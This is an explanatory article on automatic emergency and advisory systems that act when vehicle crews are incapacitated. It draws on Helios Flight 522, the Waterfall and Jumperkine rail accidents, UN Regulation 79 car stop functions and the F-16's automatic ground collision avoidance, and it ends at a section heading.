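# AI as an emergency or advisory system when crews are incapacitated: design and safety checks

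## When a crew can no longer act: the problem and the terms

Trains, cars, aircraft and spacecraft depend on people who may faint, fall asleep, have a stroke or run short of oxygen while they are in charge. Engineers have built two kinds of system to deal with this. An emergency system takes control of the vehicle when set conditions arise or someone presses its button. An advisory system gives warnings or recommendations and leaves the action to a person. Both have to work when the people relying on them may be unable to check them. An airliner accident near Athens in 2005 illustrates most of the difficulties.

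### Helios Airways Flight 522

On 14 August 2005, a Boeing 737-300 of the Cypriot carrier Helios Airways left Larnaca for Prague by way of Athens with 115 passengers and six crew. All 121 died. *Aircraft Accident Report Helios Airways Flight HCY522* (2006), by Greece's air accident investigators, the AAIASB, is the fullest account. An engineer had tested the cabin for pressure leaks the night before. In the morning the cabin pressure selector was set to manual, where the engineer may have left it, so the automatic system did not pressurise the cabin as the aircraft climbed. The pilots missed the setting in their preflight routine, in the checklist before engine start and again after take-off. A green light showed that the selector was on manual, but green cockpit lights do not usually indicate a problem.

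At 12,040 feet a horn sounded because the air in the cabin had become too thin. On the 737 the same horn also warned of a wrong take-off setting, a fault that can arise only on the ground, and the pilots apparently thought it was signalling that fault. They disconnected the autopilot and pulled back the throttles, but re-engaged the automatics within seconds and kept climbing. At about 18,000 feet the passengers' oxygen masks dropped. By then the captain was radioing the company about a cooling fault, a side effect of the thin air. When a ground engineer asked the captain to confirm that the pressurisation panel was on automatic, the captain asked where the circuit breakers were. The last transmission ended at 28,900 feet, less than eight minutes after the horn first sounded.

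The autopilot levelled the aircraft off at 34,000 feet and followed the programmed route to Athens. The aircraft passed over the airport at the same height and circled in a holding pattern for over an hour. Two Greek F-16 fighters flew alongside. One of their pilots saw an empty captain's seat and a first officer slumped over the controls, but could only signal and report. Later he saw a man enter the cockpit and sit in the captain's seat. The man was a cabin attendant with a commercial pilot's licence, who had probably stayed conscious on portable oxygen. Within a minute or so, the left engine ran out of fuel and stopped. The right engine stopped ten minutes later, and the aircraft struck a hillside almost three hours after take-off.

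The automation still worked. The horn sounded, the masks fell, and the autopilot held its route for more than two hours after the last transmission. But lack of oxygen may already have dulled the judgement of the two people who received the warnings, and the autopilot was not designed to check whether anyone was still flying or to descend if no one was.

### What counts as incapacitation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, defines incapacitation in two ways in *Flight Crew Incapacitation*, a chapter of its 2012 medical manual. The medical definition covers any loss of medical fitness likely to endanger a flight. The operational definition is wider and covers any physical or mental state that makes a person perform worse. ICAO includes the wider definition because the other pilot often cannot tell a mild epileptic episode from exhaustion or a serious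 private worry, and the effect on the flight may be the same. Researchers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, use a different definition. In *In-Flight Medical Incapacitation and Impairment of U.S. Airline Pilots*, DeJohn, Wolbrink and Larcher (2004) count pilots as incapacitated only if they can perform no flight duties at all, and call anything less severe impairment. Woodruff, Thatcher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Foundations of operator state monitoring system development in aviation* that this disagreement leaves designers unsure how a monitoring system should classify what it measures.

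From here on, incapacitation means a total or partial loss of fitness that leaves a crew member unable to do the job safely. This wider definition fits the problem better than one limited to total collapse. The Helios captain could still hold a radio conversation at 20,000 feet, so a system that responded only to total collapse would have lost several minutes in which it could have acted during the climb.

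The Dutch and German aerospace centres, NLR and DLR, studied pilot incapacitation for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Their *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Rutten, Roelen and colleagues, 2024) places each case on two axes, total to partial and obvious to subtle. A cardiac arrest is total and obvious. Food poisoning is often partial and obvious, and the sufferer can usually hand over the controls. A pilot asleep behind sunglasses in a quiet cruise is totally but subtly incapacitated, and may look much like one who is awake. Someone with partial, subtle incapacitation still moves and speaks but judges or reacts badly, and may not know it. Cases also move along the axes. Thin air took the Helios pilots from partial and subtle incapacitation to total incapacitation within minutes.

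Subtle cases are more dangerous than they look. In an old simulator experiment that Rutten and colleagues cite, crews took between 30 seconds and four minutes to detect a colleague's feigned subtle incapacitation. DeJohn and colleagues add that a quarter of the sessions ended in a simulated crash. Among the cases they found in U.S. airline flying from 1993 to 1998, none of the 39 incapacitations led to an accident, but two of the impairments did. In one, a captain wearing contact lenses that corrected each eye for a different distance misjudged his height and struck the approach lights. In the other, a cargo aircraft crashed on approach after its captain had been awake for 40 of the previous 66 hours and its first officer for 47. DeJohn and colleagues think the difference arises because a pilot can easily see a colleague's seizure and deal with it, while a tired crew may not realise how badly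 it is flying.

Rutten and colleagues report that 50 to 70 per cent of in-flight incapacitations come from stomach upsets, headaches and blocked ears or sinuses, which periodic medical examinations cannot foresee. Other causes include heart attacks, disturbed heart rhythms, strokes, seizures and panic attacks. External causes such as fumes or lost cabin pressure can produce common-cause incapacitation, in which one event disables the whole crew at once. DeJohn and colleagues describe a case that came close to this. A flight engineer accidentally depressurised a Boeing 727 at 33,000 feet, and both he and the captain passed out. The first officer put on an oxygen mask and descended, and the other two recovered. The AAIASB concluded that neither pilot on Helios 522 put on a mask.

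### How often it happens

Rutten and colleagues give a rate of up to 0.45 medical incapacitations per million flight hours, based on the 39 cases that DeJohn and colleagues found in 85.7 million hours. Adding the 11 impairments that DeJohn and colleagues also found raises the rate to 0.58. For incapacitation that is both sudden and total, Rutten and colleagues reproduce estimates that Simons and colleagues calculated in 2019. The lower estimate is based on cardiovascular deaths in the general population and the upper one on hospital admissions, with a reduction because airline pilots are healthier than average.

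| Age of pilot | Lower estimate, per billion hours | Upper estimate, per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| 25–34 | 1.14 | 59.4 |
| 35–44 | 1.14 | 59.4 |
| 45–54 | 11.4 | 522 |
| 55–64 | 60.5 | 1,040 |
| 65–74 | 160 | 1,630 |

The risk rises steeply with age, but the two columns differ by a factor of about fifty for the youngest pilots and ten for the oldest, so the table is much better evidence for the trend than for any single value. A literature review by TNO (2018), a Dutch research institute, likewise found that most but not all authors report more incapacitation at higher ages.

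Regulators have used such numbers to set a limit, which the ICAO chapter derives step by step. If a country accepts one fatal airline accident in ten million flying hours and allots a hundredth of that risk to medical causes, medical incapacitation may cause one fatal accident in a billion hours. With a second pilot aboard, a sudden collapse threatens the aircraft only during about a tenth of the flight, near take-off and landing. The chapter assumes that the second pilot fails to prevent an accident in one of every hundred such collapses. Together, these two fractions cut the risk by a factor of a thousand. Each pilot in a crew of two may therefore have a risk of one incapacitation in a million hours, which is roughly 1 per cent a year, and the limit is known as the 1% rule. In the table, the upper estimate for pilots aged 55 to 64 is almost exactly at this limit.

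The factor of a thousand depends on the second pilot staying well, so it does not apply when a pilot flies alone or when one event disables both pilots. ATSB, the Australian accident investigator, counted 98 cases of pilot incapacitation between 1975 and early 2006. Ten ended in fatal accidents, all involving a single pilot.

Published incapacitation rates are hard to compare. Evans and Radcliffe (2012), in *The annual incapacitation rate of commercial pilots*, found 40 incapacitations among 16,145 British professional pilots in 2004, or 0.25 per cent a year. But they counted events off duty as well as in flight, and they defined incapacitation as being unable to act as flight crew for at least ten minutes, which differs from the American definition. Their rate is per pilot, while that of DeJohn and colleagues is per hour flown by aircraft with at least two pilots aboard. Per pilot hour,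 the American rate would be at most half the published figure. A review of heart disease among military pilots, *Endogenous Risk Factors of Cardiovascular Diseases (CVDs) in Military Professionals*, gives a range of 0.10 to 0.77 per million pilot flight hours across military and commercial flying.

Incomplete reporting also distorts the figures. DeJohn and colleagues found almost four times as many incapacitations as impairments, though impairments are milder and ought to be at least as common. They suspect that pilots do not report them. Anonymous questionnaires support this. In two surveys described in the ICAO chapter, about 30 per cent of airline pilots said they had been incapacitated in flight, most often by stomach trouble, and about 4 per cent regarded the episode as a direct threat to safety. When ICAO asked its 193 member states for data in a survey on pilots' age limits, 70 replied,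 and ICAO (2025) judged the available data neither standardised nor comparable. Grave incapacitation in airline flying is rare, probably less than one case per million flight hours, but nobody knows how often a pilot is unwell enough to fly badly but not incapacitated.

### Written rules and trained software

Neither an ordinary autopilot nor an alarm is an emergency system. An autopilot has control only because a pilot handed it over. Boeing's Crew Alertness Monitor, which Rutten and colleagues describe, is a very simple advisory system. It registers when the pilots last used certain switches and controls, and displays the message PILOT RESPONSE after a preset time without input. Boeing suppresses the message below 20,000 feet and during a climb. On a flight like Helios 522, such a monitor would have stayed blank throughout the climb and displayed its message only in the cruise, when the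 crew was already unconscious.

The monitor is also rule-based, meaning that engineers specified the condition and the response, so anyone with the specification can work out in advance what the device will do. A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a program that has processed many recordings of tired and rested faces and now sorts new faces into one group or the other. No engineer wrote its sorting rule, so its makers have to establish its reliability largely by testing it on examples that were not used in training. Few such examples exist for incapacitation, with only 39 cases in six years of American airline flying.

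Most systems in service that take control of a vehicle are rule-based, so they do not count as "artificial intelligence" under a strict definition that requires learning from data. The distinction matters for safety because an inspector can check written rules line by line, though a correctly implemented rule can still be the wrong one.

### The case for letting a machine take over

The argument for emergency systems can be put in five premises and a conclusion.

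1. Some operators will become incapacitated at work, however strict the medical checks.
2. A moving vehicle that nobody controls will sooner or later hurt someone.
3. A human replacement is not always at hand, because some operators work alone and one event can disable a whole crew.
4. A machine can establish that the crew is unfit, or respond to someone who has noticed it, and can then bring the vehicle to a safe end state, such as a stop on a runway or at the roadside.
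5. The harm such a machine does by taking over wrongly is smaller than the harm it prevents.
6. Therefore vehicles of this kind should carry one.

ICAO accepts the first premise, stating in its chapter that even much stricter medical standards would not reduce the hazard enough on their own. Helios 522 and the Australian accidents are evidence for the next two premises. People can reasonably dispute whether a given machine can detect incapacitation and bring the aircraft to safety reliably enough, and whether the benefit of its rescues outweighs the harm from its mistakes.

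If the crew is unconscious, the aircraft will fly until it runs out of fuel, so even a mediocre automatic landing would be a great improvement. But when the crew is fit, as is almost always the case, an emergency system that takes over replaces a competent pilot and can only make things worse. Suppose a system took over by mistake once in a million flight hours. At a rate of 0.45 incapacitations per million hours, it would take control from healthy crews about twice for every pilot who had collapsed. The ratio is worse on an airliner, because most collapses leave a second pilot who can land without help.

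Most automation relies on a person to watch it and step in when it errs. If everyone aboard is incapacitated, nobody there can see that the system has chosen a flooded runway or misread the aircraft's height. The system may then be acting unattended, meaning that no person, aboard or elsewhere, can notice, question or stop what it does. When the crew cannot supervise, safeguards have to come from the system's design, from people outside the vehicle who can follow events and perhaps intervene, and from investigators who review what happened.

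An override lets a person cancel the system or take back control. Without one, a healthy crew has no defence against a faulty system. But a crew can also use it to cancel a system that is right. The Helios captain, who answered a correct hint about the pressurisation panel with a question about circuit breakers, might well have cancelled an automatic descent as one more false alarm. A pilot who meant to crash could use the override too. Designers have to decide whether they fear the crew's errors or the system's errors more, and the answer may differ between cars and airliners.

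### False and missed activation

An emergency system can fail by taking control when the crew is fit or the danger is not real (a false activation), or by staying passive when the crew is incapacitated (a missed activation).

A timer shows why reducing one error tends to increase the other. If a system takes control whenever the pilot has touched nothing for ten minutes, it will sometimes act against healthy pilots, who may well touch nothing for that long in a quiet cruise. Raising the limit to thirty minutes removes most of those errors, but a pilot who has collapsed may then go half an hour before the system acts. Fit and unfit people overlap in the quantity the system measures, so moving the threshold only exchanges one error for the other. Medical sensors have the same weakness. Rutten and colleagues write that high sensitivity brings many false warnings, whereas with a stricter setting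 a pilot must have been asleep or dead for several minutes before the algorithm can reliably register it.

Better information can reduce both errors at once. A designer may combine several measurements, so that a still hand counts for little unless the eyes have also closed. The system may also sound a warning and wait for a response. Since a healthy person would answer, silence is evidence of incapacitation. This method is cheap and needs no medical sensor, but it takes too long when a vehicle is seconds from a collision.

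### Six questions

Emergency systems for trains, cars and aircraft differ too much for a direct comparison of their parts to be much use, but the same six questions apply to all of them and, with small changes, to advisory systems.

1. What triggers the system? It may be a button, a timer, a sensor reading or a predicted collision, and the choice largely determines which of the two errors is more likely.
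2. How does it warn? A warning gives a fit person the chance to object, provided that the person can tell it from other alarms. The Helios horn failed on this point.
3. Who can cancel it? The override may belong to the crew, to a passenger, to someone on the ground or to nobody.
4. What may it do? Braking in a straight line is a far smaller power than choosing an airport and landing there.
5. In what state does it leave the vehicle? A car can stop almost anywhere, though not safely in every lane. An aeroplane must keep flying until it reaches a runway.
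6. Who is told? Other traffic has to keep clear, and the people aboard may need a doctor within minutes.

No device on Helios 522 reported that its crew had stopped responding. The company's dispatcher could no longer reach the pilots and, at 06:29, nine minutes after the last transmission, asked controllers in Nicosia to try. Controllers in Athens alerted the Greek air force at about 07:16. Its fighters reached the aircraft at 08:24, when the left engine had 26 minutes of fuel remaining.

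## Trains and cars that stop when the driver does not respond

Unlike Helios 522, many trains carry a device that keeps checking whether the operator is still active and stops the vehicle if not. Some cars and coaches now have similar systems. Because these vehicles can end an emergency by braking, their systems are the simplest to study. Even simple checks can fail, though, and on the railways they have failed in ways that people had pointed out years before.

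### The pedal and the button

A dead man's device requires the driver to keep holding down a pedal or twisting a sprung handle. If the driver stops, the device cuts the power and applies the emergency brakes at once, without a warning. The Tangara, an electric train that entered service around Sydney in 1988, had both a pedal and a handle, and the driver could use either. The pedal had to stay in a middle position, so too much pressure triggered the brakes as well as too little, presumably to catch a driver who slumped forward onto it.

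A vigilance device requires repeated action. A timer runs while the train moves, and the driver restarts it by pressing a button. On task-linked versions, moving the throttle or the brake restarts it too, since a driver who is working the controls is evidently not unconscious. The activity monitors in airliner cockpits use the same principle. ATSB's *Collision between freight trains 7MP5 and 2K66* (2024) sets out the cycle on one class of Australian freight locomotive when a driver works alone:

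1. For 40 seconds without any input, nothing happens.
2. A warning light comes on for 10 seconds.
3. A sound joins the light for another 10 seconds.
4. If the driver has still done nothing, the brakes stop the train.

With two people in the cab, the first step may last up to 90 seconds.

A dead man's pedal reacts immediately when released, but a dead weight can hold it down. A button that the driver must press once a minute avoids this problem but reacts more slowly. At 72 km/h, a train travels 1.2 kilometres in the minute between the driver's last input and the start of braking. Railways therefore combine the two devices. The Australian Rail Track Corporation's *Standard for Driver Safety Systems* (2005) lists a dead man's device with a train stop, which brakes a train that passes a red signal, and a fuller version that adds task-linked vigilance.

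### Waterfall

On 31 January 2003, a four-car Tangara train left Waterfall station, south of Sydney, at 07:12:51 with 47 passengers, a driver at the front and a guard at the rear. The driver applied full power shortly after leaving the platform. A driver would normally then shut off the power, coast, and brake for a left-hand curve with a 60 km/h limit. This train accelerated for about 70 seconds and entered the curve at roughly 117 km/h. About 110 km/h was enough to overturn it. The train rolled over, hit the masts carrying the overhead wires and ran into a rock cutting. The driver and six passengers died, and the other 42 people aboard were injured. The fullest technical account is *Waterfall*, the NSW Ministry of Transport's report of the official railway safety investigation.

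The investigators thought it highly probable that the driver had become incapacitated, possibly because of a heart condition. The other possible cause they considered was fatigue, as he was on his second early shift after a five-week holiday. They had to work out the train's speed from signalling records because the railway had never switched on its two data loggers. At the last two stations, the driver had stopped 22 and 15 metres past the marker. The day before, he had overshot the first by three metres and had not overshot the second. If the longer overshoots were early signs of trouble, he was subtly incapacitated before he became totally incapacitated, and no device on the train measured anything that would have revealed it.

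The pedal should have detected the driver's collapse. On the Tangaras that the investigators measured, it took 84 to 96 newtons to set the pedal but only 39 to 54 newtons (the weight of about 4 to 5.5 kilograms) to keep it set. The driver weighed about 118 kilograms. Police volunteers of his build pretended to be unconscious in a simulator and later in the unused cab of a moving train, and the weight of their legs alone could keep the pedal in its middle position. The investigators concluded that the driver's legs had probably held it there too. A separate judicial inquiry, the Special Commission, also found in its interim report that the pedal had stayed set after he collapsed, according to the archive entry at Research Data Australia. In its report on an earlier collision, the ATSB had noted that the weight of a lower leg can hold such a pedal at the correct pressure, whether or not the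 driver is incapacitated.

The railway had known about this fault for 14 years. In November 1988 one of its driving instructors wrote in a memorandum that "the weight of my legs will hold the deadman during motoring". The manufacturer replied in 1990 that it could not reproduce the effect, and in 1991 that it was theoretically possible for a driver heavier than 115 kilograms. Nobody then corrected the fault. Some drivers had also learned to defeat the deadman pedal by wedging a flagstick between it and the desk. Investigators examined 29 cars at random and found the wear marks this leaves in every one, though maintenance staff may have made some of them. Drivers had also complained of strain injuries from the controls. The report does not connect these complaints to the wedging, but a safety device that is uncomfortable for healthy drivers every day gives them a reason to disable it.

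The railway relied on the guard as the second safeguard if the driver was incapacitated. He could have called the driver on the intercom, rung the bell or applied the emergency brake from his own cab. He did none of these, and the investigators gave several reasons. The train had been running fast for a quarter of an hour, and other drivers often exceeded the limit on that stretch, so high speed alone would not have alarmed him. He knew the driver as a careful man. The guard was probably very tired himself. His training had never covered how to recognise a runaway train, and some guards were reluctant to challenge drivers. He said he realised something was wrong only when the train did not brake at the usual place, which was too late.

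Sydney's suburban trains had no vigilance device. A study for the Special Commission concluded that a device of the kind already used on some intercity trains would have braked in time, because it only had to slow the train by about 10 km/h. The Ministry's investigators accepted this but warned that on another stretch of line a train could reach its overturning speed in less time than the shortest vigilance cycle, so they rejected vigilance devices as a complete substitute for a dead man's device.

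Among their recommendations were these:

- The railway should correct the pedal for drivers heavier than 110 kilograms.
- Operators should make sure that nothing in a cab could defeat a safety device, on purpose or by accident.
- The regulator should pay for research into tamper-proof, continuous monitoring of drivers' alertness.
- Medical standards should aim to predict incapacitating illness, and drivers and guards should train as crews.

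The Special Commission asked for at least two independent engineering defences against driver incapacitation on every train. ONRSR's *Status of Waterfall rail accident recommendations* (2018), from Australia's national rail regulator, lists that recommendation as implemented. The Commission also wanted automatic train protection, which monitors a train's speed and brakes it when it exceeds what the track or signals allow. That work was still unfinished fifteen years after the accident, with a target date in 2021. Such a system would have braked the Waterfall train for going too fast, without determining whether the driver was ill.

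By 07:18 the control centre staff knew that the overhead power had failed near Waterfall, that there was a fault on the track and that the driver did not answer, but for some time no one put these facts together and understood what had happened. The electrical controllers tried to restore power to the fallen wires while passengers were climbing out. However, the wreck had disturbed the electrical circuits in the opposite track, which turned a signal red and stopped an oncoming train with about 800 people aboard some four kilometres away.

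### Pressing the button half asleep

Sixteen years later, a freight train with a working vigilance device ran into the back of another at Jumperkine in Western Australia. It was two in the morning, and the driver, who was alone, had passed 33 green signals in a row over more than two hours. The train then passed a yellow signal and a red one without slowing. About 800 metres beyond the red signal, it hit a stationary grain train at 41 km/h, and the driver died. The ATSB attributed the accident to fatigue and found too little evidence to conclude that the driver had been medically incapacitated, although the driver was subtly incapacitated in the wider sense used here.

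The locomotive's recorder shows that early in the journey the driver usually pressed the button while only the light was on. In the last 35 minutes the responses slowed, and most came after the sound had started. For about six minutes before the red signal, the driver did nothing except press the button. The last press came roughly 20 seconds before the train passed that signal.

The device worked as designed. It stops the train if the driver takes longer than a fixed time to respond, and this driver never did. The lengthening delays were a fair sign of falling alertness, but the device did not use them. Four months earlier, another driver for the same company had passed a red signal at Beckwith. The company judged that this driver was probably asleep, and had also kept answering alerts after the sound began. Its investigators had recommended random intervals between alerts, a more complicated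 response than a single press, and equipment that tracks the driver's eyes and head. None of the measures the company judged practicable was in place by the night of the Jumperkine collision.

After a collision in Georgia in 1990, American investigators concluded that a driver could reset the device by reflex. After an Australian collision in 1997, researchers at Monash University filmed drivers in their cabs and found that many pressed the button before the light came on, so that they no longer needed to look at it. Drivers told them of pressing an imaginary button in the car on the way home, or on a sleeping partner. A 1998 analysis for the Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates American railways, explains that the device registers whether a driver is active, while safety depends on whether the driver is attending to the line. The device can therefore give a needless alert to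 a driver who is watching the track with still hands, and fail to alert one who presses the button half asleep.

Random intervals and harder responses should help because they make the task less automatic, but they also demand more from alert drivers for hours at a time. The driver's responses had been slowing, and the locomotive could report such a trend to a controller, who could then call the driver. This would need no new sensor, but it would have helped little on this line unless the controllers also changed how they worked. The controller received an alarm when the train passed the red signal but took about 42 seconds to call, and did not make it an emergency call. By then the driver had seen the other train and was braking, and the trains collided five seconds later. The company afterwards put a second person in the cab between midnight and six, and the track operator began to require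 an emergency radio call whenever a train passes the end of its permitted route.

The train would still have hit the obstruction if the driver had collapsed completely at the red signal. At 72 km/h, it would have covered the remaining 800 metres in 40 seconds, and the device would not have started braking for 60 seconds.

### How a car takes over

A car can use more information than a locomotive. Sensors in the steering wheel register the touch or small movements of the driver's hands, and a camera may follow the driver's eyes and head position. The car also tracks when the driver last used the pedals, indicator or other controls. None of these signals is conclusive alone. A relaxed driver on a straight road barely moves the wheel, sunglasses may hide the eyes, and a weight on the wheel can be mistaken for a hand, much as the flagstick was mistaken for a foot.

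The car therefore prompts the driver to respond, as the vigilance device does. Designs differ between manufacturers, but the car usually shows a message on the display first, then sounds an alert that grows louder. Some cars then brake briefly or tug the seat belt, which may wake a sleeping driver. A locomotive pulling a long freight train could hardly jolt its driver in this way. If the driver still does not respond, the car stays in its lane, slows down and switches on its hazard lights. Once stopped, it applies the parking brake, and it may unlock the doors and place an emergency call that gives its position. A driver who recovers can take back control at most points by steering or using the pedals.

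This sequence works well when a driver faints or falls into a deep sleep. It works less well for someone in the Jumperkine driver's condition, because a drowsy or confused person may touch the wheel at each warning and restart the count. Cars have a separate advisory system for that state, which estimates drowsiness and suggests a break. Under European Union rules, the manufacturer first validates the drowsiness warning, then the approval authority examines the documents and runs its own verification tests.

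### What the rules require

UN Regulation No. 79, on steering equipment, is the international rule for cars that take over the steering in such an emergency. It calls the system a risk mitigation function. *Description of Risk Mitigation Function (RMF)*, a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle rule-making, reproduces a draft definition. Under that draft, the function may steer the car automatically only after the driver has become unresponsive, and only for a limited time, to bring the car to a safe stop within a target area. The draft does not define what counts as unresponsive or what makes a stop safe.

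Carmakers were already selling systems that stop the car when the driver does not respond before there was a rule for them. Authorities had approved some as corrective steering, a category that Germany's delegate said was not really meant for them, and a revision of UN Regulation No. 79 was about to end such approvals from September 2021. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2021) records how the delegates responded. Britain saw the benefit but found it unclear how robust the communication between car and driver would be. Sweden was still weighing the effect on traffic safety. Germany could accept a function that kept the vehicle in its lane, but called lane changes a precedent and asked whether all types of vehicle should be allowed to make them on all types of road, and how they would affect pedestrians. The carmakers' association, OICA, replied that an assessment under the regulation's Annex 6, which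 covers both normal operation and faults, would settle these points. The delegates agreed that taking existing systems off the market would be a problem. In June 2021 they adopted the function by seven votes to none, with 27 abstentions.

When Norway asked about known risks, OICA answered that zero risk did not exist, but that it knew of no critical situation or crash that these systems had caused, and of no police report that suggested one. This is weak evidence. If a car stops by mistake and nobody hits it, the police write no report. If the system fails to react to an unconscious driver, the crash looks like any other in which a driver fell ill. When it works, police find a sick person in a parked car. To estimate false and missed activations, an investigator would need two counts that the record of the debate does not contain. One is of all activations, with the driver's condition at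 each, and the other is of incapacitated drivers whose cars had the function but did not activate it.

Even the moment when the system intervenes has proved hard to establish. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a January 2026 amendment, the regulation requires a check that the driver receives suitable warnings, timed in relation to the intervention. Testers therefore need to know when the intervention begins, but it begins with a change in the car's software that may not be visible from the driver's seat. A car that is slowing down may still be warning the driver or may already have taken over. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025), France proposed in November 2025 that manufacturers be required to supply an objective method of establishing the moment, so that testers can check the warnings and hazard lights against it. GlobalAutoRegs reports that OICA proposed an alternative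 in January 2026 and that the working group postponed the question to its next session. Without an agreed starting point, investigators also cannot establish how long a driver had to object before the car acted.

Related rules are also changing. UN Regulation No. 171, set out in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), took effect in September 2024 and covers systems that help a driver control the car. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025) describes a further revision of Regulation No. 79, adopted by the UN forum in March 2026, that allows the approval of automated vehicles with no manual controls. A passenger's collapse does not affect how such a vehicle drives, but nobody aboard can correct its steering by hand.

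Japan's transport ministry wrote separate design guides for systems that slow down and stop, systems that pull over, and systems that pull over on local roads. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 79* lists the guides among the papers for a UN task force in 2021. Each successive type of system must perceive more. To brake in its lane, a vehicle needs to follow the lane markings. To pull over, it must also find a free space and check the traffic beside it, and on a local road it may meet side turnings, cyclists and pedestrians.

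ABC magazine (2018), an Australian trade publication, reported that from that summer Hino would fit an emergency stop system as standard to its Selega, a Japanese sightseeing coach, and that the driver, the tour guide or a passenger could activate it. For an obvious collapse, a button is probably better than any sensor, since a passenger in the front row can see that the driver has slumped over the wheel. The button also shows passengers that they are allowed to act, whereas the Waterfall guard's training never made that clear to him. It doesn't help if the passengers are all asleep, and it helps little if the driver's incapacitation is subtle. A frightened or malicious passenger could also use it to stop the coach when the driver is healthy. A sensible design would give the driver a moment to cancel a passenger's request, and would brake gently enough not to throw anyone who had stood up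 to reach the button.

### Is a stopped vehicle safe?

All these systems treat standing still as the safe end state. But the grain train at Jumperkine was hit by another train while stopped as its signals required, with a yellow and a red signal behind it. A third train still had permission to pass the wreckage on the next track because controllers did not know about the collision. Since then, the track operator has held following trains at the previous station where possible until the stopped train moves off. A car that stops in a motorway lane has only its own lights to warn the traffic behind it.

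A rough calculation shows the danger of stopping in a traffic lane. At 120 km/h, an approaching driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, travels about 50 metres before braking and 80 while braking. A driver who recognises the stopped car from less than 130 metres away will hit it or have to swerve. If 20 vehicles a minute use the lane and help takes ten minutes to arrive, 200 drivers must each notice the car in time. Assuming one driver in 10,000 fails to, the chance of a collision is about 2 per cent. In heavy traffic, a queue soon shields the stopped car, but the danger moves to the end of the queue. At night fewer cars come, but their drivers have less warning.

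Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how sure the system is. Call the expected harm from stopping S, and assume that it is the same whether or not the driver is fit. Call the expected harm from letting the car run on with an unfit driver C, and treat the harm from leaving a fit driver alone as negligible. If p is the probability that the driver really is unfit, stopping is the better choice when

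p × C > S, or p > S/C.

If an abandoned car is almost certain to crash, and the two kinds of crash are equally bad, the 2 per cent above means that the system should stop the car once it is more than 2 per cent sure that the driver is incapacitated. Unanswered warnings would normally be enough to pass that threshold. The calculation therefore supports stopping even in a live lane when the only alternative is an uncontrolled car. If the car can reach the hard shoulder without causing a crash as it changes lanes, the calculation favours stopping there instead, because S is much smaller. The German delegate's doubts about lane changes concerned this trade-off.

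A tunnel raises S. There may be no shoulder, a bend can hide the stopped car from approaching drivers, and smoke from a collision fire cannot easily escape. Rescuers may take longer to arrive, and the car may lose the satellite signal used to tell them where it is. If S were ten times higher than on the open motorway, the system would need 20 per cent confidence before stopping, and it would often do better to drive on. At 80 km/h a car covers a kilometre in 45 seconds, so it could leave a short tunnel before stopping. But the system would need a map to identify the tunnel, and it would have to keep steering safely with nobody watching. The draft definition sensibly limits how long the function may steer, to prevent an emergency function from becoming an unsupervised driver, but a strict limit could force a car to stop in the tunnel. In a long tunnel, 45 seconds may not be enough to get out,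 and driving to the far end would delay help too long for someone in cardiac arrest.

Stopping is nearly always safer than letting a vehicle keep moving with nobody in control, but it is sometimes much less safe than driving a little further first.

Ground vehicles have a great advantage over aircraft because they need no further control once they have stopped. A car braking gently at 3 metres per second squared stops from 120 km/h in about 11 seconds and 185 metres, so the automation has to work without error for only a short time. Engineers can even design a train so that a failure stops it. Air pressure in a pipe along the train keeps the brakes off, and if the pipe breaks, the pressure falls and the brakes come on.

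Cutting the power helps to stop a train, but an aeroplane has to keep moving through the air to stay up, so cutting its power starts a descent wherever it is. To make the aircraft as safe as a car stopped at the roadside, an automatic landing system has to choose a runway, descend clear of terrain and other aircraft, line up, touch down and brake, and it must keep working throughout.

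## Automatic ground collision avoidance in the F-16

A few seconds of automatic control can save an aeroplane that is about to hit the ground if its pilot will soon recover. Fighter pilots are especially at risk because a hard turn can make them faint briefly. Since 2014 the U.S. Air Force has flown F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), software that pulls the aircraft out of a dive at the last possible moment and then returns control to the pilot.

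### Why fighter pilots lose consciousness

Pilots measure the load on their bodies in g, where 1g is normal weight. In a 9g turn, a pilot's blood weighs nine times as much as usual and sinks towards the legs. Less of it returns to the heart, and the brain runs short of oxygen. Without protection, many people cannot keep enough blood flowing to the brain above about 4 to 5g, according to *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation*. Their vision turns grey and then black before they faint. *The +Gz-induced loss of consciousness curve* reports that when the load rises quickly past 5g, people faint after 9.7 seconds on average.

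To avoid fainting under high G-forces, pilots tense their muscles and wear a suit that squeezes the legs and abdomen. These measures help, but *The +Gz recovery of consciousness curve* calls complete prevention doubtful. *From G tolerance to physiological state monitoring* includes surveys in which 14.8 per cent of 809 British fighter aircrew and 9 per cent of 65 Australian fighter pilots said they had fainted this way. Complete incapacitation lasts 12 seconds on average, followed by 15 seconds of recovery, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025).

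Spatial disorientation is a form of subtle incapacitation that affects pilots who are awake. In cloud or at night, a pilot has no horizon to look at, and the balance organs of the inner ear cannot distinguish steady flight from some turns or dives. A pilot may feel level while diving upside down.

A warning does not reliably reach an incapacitated pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona fainted in a turn at more than 8g. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes what followed. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice called "altitude, altitude" and later "pull up". The instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered the student three times to recover, with growing alarm. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level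 and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the student regained consciousness during the pull-up and added to it.

Radio calls can wake an unconscious pilot if the aircraft is high enough to give him time to recover. In December 2025, a Taiwanese F-16 pilot fainted and his aircraft fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before a wingman's repeated calls woke him, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026). In April 2018, a pilot of the Thunderbirds, the U.S. Air Force display team, had too little time. He went quickly from minus 2 to plus 8.56g, a change that sharply lowers the body's tolerance to g-forces. He was incapacitated for five seconds and began to recover about one second before impact, Air Force Times (2018) reported. The F-16 had gone through six manual warning systems before the Automatic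 Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

### How the system works

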